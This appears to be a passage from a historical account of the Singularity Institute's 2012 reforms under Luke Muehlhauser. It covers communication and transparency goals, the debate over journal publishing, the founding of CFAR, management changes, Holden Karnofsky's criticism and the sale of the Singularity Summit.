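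The plan was therefore an easy standard to meet, and Muehlhauser himself judged whether the institute had met it. In July 2012 he reviewed the plan goal by goal and repeated his conclusions in a fundraising appeal, *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012). He wrote "Check" beside all four priorities, but added that the institute was "a bit behind where I hoped we'd be by now".

### Telling supporters what the institute was doing

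Muehlhauser started with communication. By May 2012 he had held three question-and-answer sessions, the first on video. He also began monthly reports. In the first, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), he wrote that supporters often complained of being "in the dark" about what the staff did all day, and he agreed that the institute had communicated badly. By July a newsletter had replaced the reports.

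Some readers wanted to hear more about the research. One told him that saying the staff had done "a ton of work" communicated nothing, and that even a line about fixing some problems with timeless decision theory would be better. Muehlhauser accepted this and gave examples, including work on which technologies it would be safest to develop first.

Another reader doubted that detail would help, and suggested that people mostly give to a charity because they feel warmly towards it and that each additional statement gives them something new to disagree with. The fundraising results don't support this, though they are weak evidence. The winter drive had raised about $40,000 when the December report came out, and it finished well above its $100,000 target, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012). In July one donor gave twice the usual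 amount, partly because of the attitude the institute had shown in answering Karnofsky.

The plan also included nine transparency goals based on the guidelines of Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities. By July 2012 the institute had met six of them by publishing its tax forms, listing its board members, and adopting policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers, officers' pay and privacy. A record-keeping policy was on the way. Muehlhauser had dropped the goal of five independent board members because he had heard too many "nightmare stories" about large boards.

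The remaining goal was to publish audited accounts. One reader said a friend studying accounting would never donate to a charity without them. Muehlhauser replied that an auditor would need cleaner books, and that the institute needed donations to pay a bookkeeper to produce them. He promised to use any gift earmarked for an audit for that purpose.

The six goals the institute met mostly involved writing documents and putting them online. An audit and more independent board members would have given outsiders some power to check the staff, which mattered more after the theft.

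### Rigor and the journals

In the video session, a reader asked what Muehlhauser would do about the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". He first took the question to be about academic journals, which he had already changed his mind about.

In March 2011, before he held a position at the institute, Muehlhauser had argued for publishing in journals in a Less Wrong post, *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*. He thought that if the institute did so, donors would take it more seriously, staff would spend less time answering the same questions, and other researchers would understand the problems and might help solve them. Some readers took the post as an ultimatum. He denied this and said he was writing a journal-quality paper on Friendly AI himself.

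Soon after he arrived in April, he wrote a second post, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He wrote that work Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had put online seemed to have had more influence than their journal articles. He added that journal articles took a lot of time and money, and that reviewers disliked unfamiliar ideas. He suggested that the institute could instead collaborate with established academics, as Carl Shulman was doing.

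In the video, Muehlhauser added that journals took between four months and two years to publish a paper, and that much of an author's work was adjusting sentences after the important ideas were on paper. He wanted most of the institute's research to appear as blog posts and working papers. He gave the example of decision theory, where Yudkowsky had described some open problems on Less Wrong, readers had proposed solutions, and the work had advanced through a workshop and a mailing list.

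The reader who had asked about rigor then said he wanted to see a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within fifteen years. Muehlhauser liked the idea, as long as the book did not explain how to build dangerous systems. He estimated that the institute had "something like 30-40 papers just waiting to be written". He said the thinking was already done and the institute lacked only people to write the papers.

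He also appealed for mathematicians and computer scientists, and named Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, as the kind of person the institute needed. He would give Tao problems such as how an agent should make decisions when it can rewrite the code it uses to decide, and how an AI could keep the same goals after revising its basic picture of what exists in the world. If someone gave the institute $100 million, he expected to spend it on arguing the case in person to the best mathematicians, physicists, philosophers and AI researchers, and hiring those he convinced.

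One dissatisfied commenter asked, if the institute was so focused on solving the most important problems, "then where is the progress?" The commenter thought Yudkowsky's draft on timeless decision theory was a step in the right direction, but that the discipline of submitting it to a journal would improve it. Muehlhauser answered, "I couldn't agree more," and said he talked about publishing "almost non-stop" inside the institute.

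Another commenter predicted that the institute would consider most real progress too dangerous to release. The first commenter noted that this would leave the institute stuck, because it had to show results to attract money and researchers. Muehlhauser doubted that most of the work was so dangerous, and pointed out that he was writing a public document on the open problems.

His estimate of 30 to 40 papers did little to answer the criticism about rigor. Nobody outside the institute could judge a paper before it was written, and people often find holes in an argument when they write it out in full.

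The first improvement he listed in May 2012 was that the institute had more peer-reviewed publications coming in 2012 "than in all past years combined". He had also hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to write up timeless decision theory for a leading philosophy journal.

These positions are more compatible than they seem. Muehlhauser had said in the video that a journal article would sometimes be worth the trouble, and many of the publications he was counting were book chapters and conference papers. Publishing in journals is a slow way to solve a problem, but it does help persuade strangers that an organisation is serious, and as director he had to raise money from them.

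The number of publications is harder to accept as a measure of research progress. In December 2011, Muehlhauser had described the papers he was working on as summaries of what people already knew, which would make later research easier. He thought only one of them, on open problems, could be a significant advance.

### The research by the end of 2012

In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser repeated the claim about peer-reviewed publications but admitted that some of those scheduled for 2012 had been delayed until 2013. The late ones included his own chapters with Anna Salamon and Louie Helm and a chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He had warned about such delays when he argued against journals.

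Whether the Singularity Institute produced more papers in 2012 than in all earlier years combined depends on who counts as part of the institute. Its tally included papers by its research associates, outside researchers affiliated with it, and it acknowledged that the staff alone might only have equaled the earlier total. Two of the associates' papers were by Bill Hibbard, a retired computer scientist whom the institute announced as a new associate only in December 2012. The staff did write more than before, but the record was less impressive than Muehlhauser made it sound.

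Yudkowsky's series on open problems in Friendly AI was late too. In July 2012 Muehlhauser told readers to expect it from late August, and he planned for Yudkowsky to finish it before January. In late September a reader asked whether it was still coming. A post labelled the second in the series was on Less Wrong by June 2013, so the series probably began that year. The delay held up other plans, because Muehlhauser wanted to use the series to show mathematicians that they could work on Friendly AI. It also weakened his reply to Karnofsky. One reader complained that every question seemed to get the same answer, that Yudkowsky's next series would cover it.

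The institute had also done little to estimate the current level of risk from AI, another goal in the plan. Muehlhauser said in July that he wished he had the money to hire someone for it. Later that year Kaj Sotala of the institute and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a study of 257 predictions about AI. They found that many forecasters since the 1950s had expected human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, and that experts seemed to predict no better than anyone else. The institute later warned that an error in the data had affected these findings.

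Recruitment went better, and by July the institute had added half a dozen research associates and nearly a dozen remote researchers. In November Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Barasz met at its Berkeley headquarters for a week to work on one mathematical problem in Friendly AI. The institute wanted to learn how large a research team should be and whether the problem was tractable, and it had not counted on a result. The participants thought they had found enough for one to three papers, though they were judging their own unpublished work. The week's work was much closer to what Muehlhauser had asked for in the video than another survey article would have been.

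### A separate home for rationality training

Muehlhauser said in the video that many people did not see what rationality had to do with AI, so the institute would move most of its rationality work to a new organization and let donors support either one. The staff called the new organization "Rationality Org". Salamon and Yudkowsky planned it and tested lessons on different groups, and Yudkowsky intended to return to AI full time once it had started.

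It became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). By July 2012 it had obtained tax-exempt status, tested more than 18 hours of lessons and run two pilot retreats. Participants in the May retreat rated how glad they were to have come at an average of 9.4 out of 10. CFAR was also preparing a summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers, most of whom had placed in the top 50 of the USA Math Olympiad or done as well in a similar contest. Muehlhauser called it perhaps the most impressive thing the institute did that year.

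Karnofsky questioned whether these people had anything special to teach. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but he compared them to good essays about basketball, which do not prove that the author can play. He wanted to see successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations. Muehlhauser replied that rationality, as psychologists use the word, does not mean worldly success. But he conceded that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality, and said that improving it was one reason he had given internally for helping to launch CFAR.

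CFAR began to collect better evidence than the institute had for the 2011 Minicamp. In June 2012 it started a year-long randomised study of reasoning ability and success in life. The study's results were not available by the end of 2012, so the evidence for the training was still largely the enthusiasm of participants.

The new organisation also took a lot of the institute's time. Muehlhauser said this was the main reason the rest of the plan was behind schedule.

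Yudkowsky's books on rationality did not go well either. By December 2011 he had finished a proposal for the first book, *The Science of Changing Your Mind*, and the institute was looking for an agent. The book itself was already mostly written. By July the books were on hold, and the institute had a bestselling science author on retainer to try writing them that autumn. One reader called this the only part of the review that "really disappointed me". The staff had expected in the plan that Yudkowsky would finish the books even if donations did not grow, so Muehlhauser was generous to mark outreach as done.

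### Ordinary management

Muehlhauser could show the most concrete results in management. In December 2011 Helm finished the donor database, and Jesse Liptrap, a longtime donor from outside the staff, began training as treasurer. Tomer Kagan, who ran the technology company Quixey, joined the board.

By May 2012 all staff shared their work logs with Muehlhauser, and he shared his with them and the board. He kept spreadsheets of what each major project cost. Three or four people regularly checked the bank accounts. He had moved most work to remote collaborators so that the staff could concentrate on what only they could do. He planned to put in 5% to 20% of the hours on his own papers and write the final drafts.

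Muehlhauser wrote that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". Two months later it had arranged a line of credit and begun to advertise its jobs, but it was still interviewing bookkeepers and had no finished orientation materials for new staff. He had decided against job descriptions because roles in such a small organisation changed too quickly.

Muehlhauser wrote the May list in answer to Karnofsky, who had criticized much more than the institute's bookkeeping. Karnofsky thought the institute argued its case poorly, avoided tests that might show it was failing, and still had few impressive endorsements. He considered the theft a major failure of hiring or internal controls. He also thought the institute's activities didn't match its goals, since the staff seemed to spend most of their time on Less Wrong, rationality training and popular books rather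 than on AI.

Karnofsky made an exception for the people now in charge, Muehlhauser and Helm. He wrote that they were "a step forward" in their interest in transparency and in testing their own rationality, and that he would not be surprised to see some improvement in the coming years. But he had little basis yet for judging them, so he judged the institute on its record and advised donors to hold back their money. His praise is more useful than a supporter's because he had no reason to flatter them, though he was praising their attitude more than anything they had achieved.

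Karnofsky offered to read up to 50,000 words of official reply. Muehlhauser submitted three pieces totalling 13,940 words, one of them by Yudkowsky. He explained the gap between the institute's goals and its activities by saying that a Friendly AI team would need a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. The institute had lacked both until very recently, so it had worked on building a community that might provide them. A reader who showed the reply to a group of sceptics reported that one of them summed it up as "yes we are bad but we will improve".

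### Selling the Summit

Money was still short in the summer of 2012. One donor had failed to pay a $46,000 pledge despite repeated reminders. Muehlhauser knew one or two people who wanted to write technical papers from Yudkowsky's work and were able to, but he couldn't afford to hire them. Donors were impatient for a shift to research on Friendly AI, he wrote, and he had been "fighting for" it since he became director. In the meantime he had to ask them to pay for fixing the organisation, which few people find exciting.

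One of his aims for the rest of the year was to run the Summit with less staff time. In December 2012 the institute announced that it had sold the conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation. The institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion and would still help to produce the Summit in some years. It put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team.

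The institute had parted with both its rationality training and its conference, the Summit. Selling the Summit meant losing a source of money and one of the institute's main ways of reaching new people, but Muehlhauser thought the community of supporters was now large enough. He announced "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", and in MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012) the institute asked for gifts to pay for that research, with donors matching up to $115,000. By the end of 2012 he had removed much of the work that competed with AI research for the staff's time, but he had left most of the research for 2013.

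Muehlhauser left the institute in 2015 for a research job at GiveWell, which Karnofsky had co-founded. He later led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.
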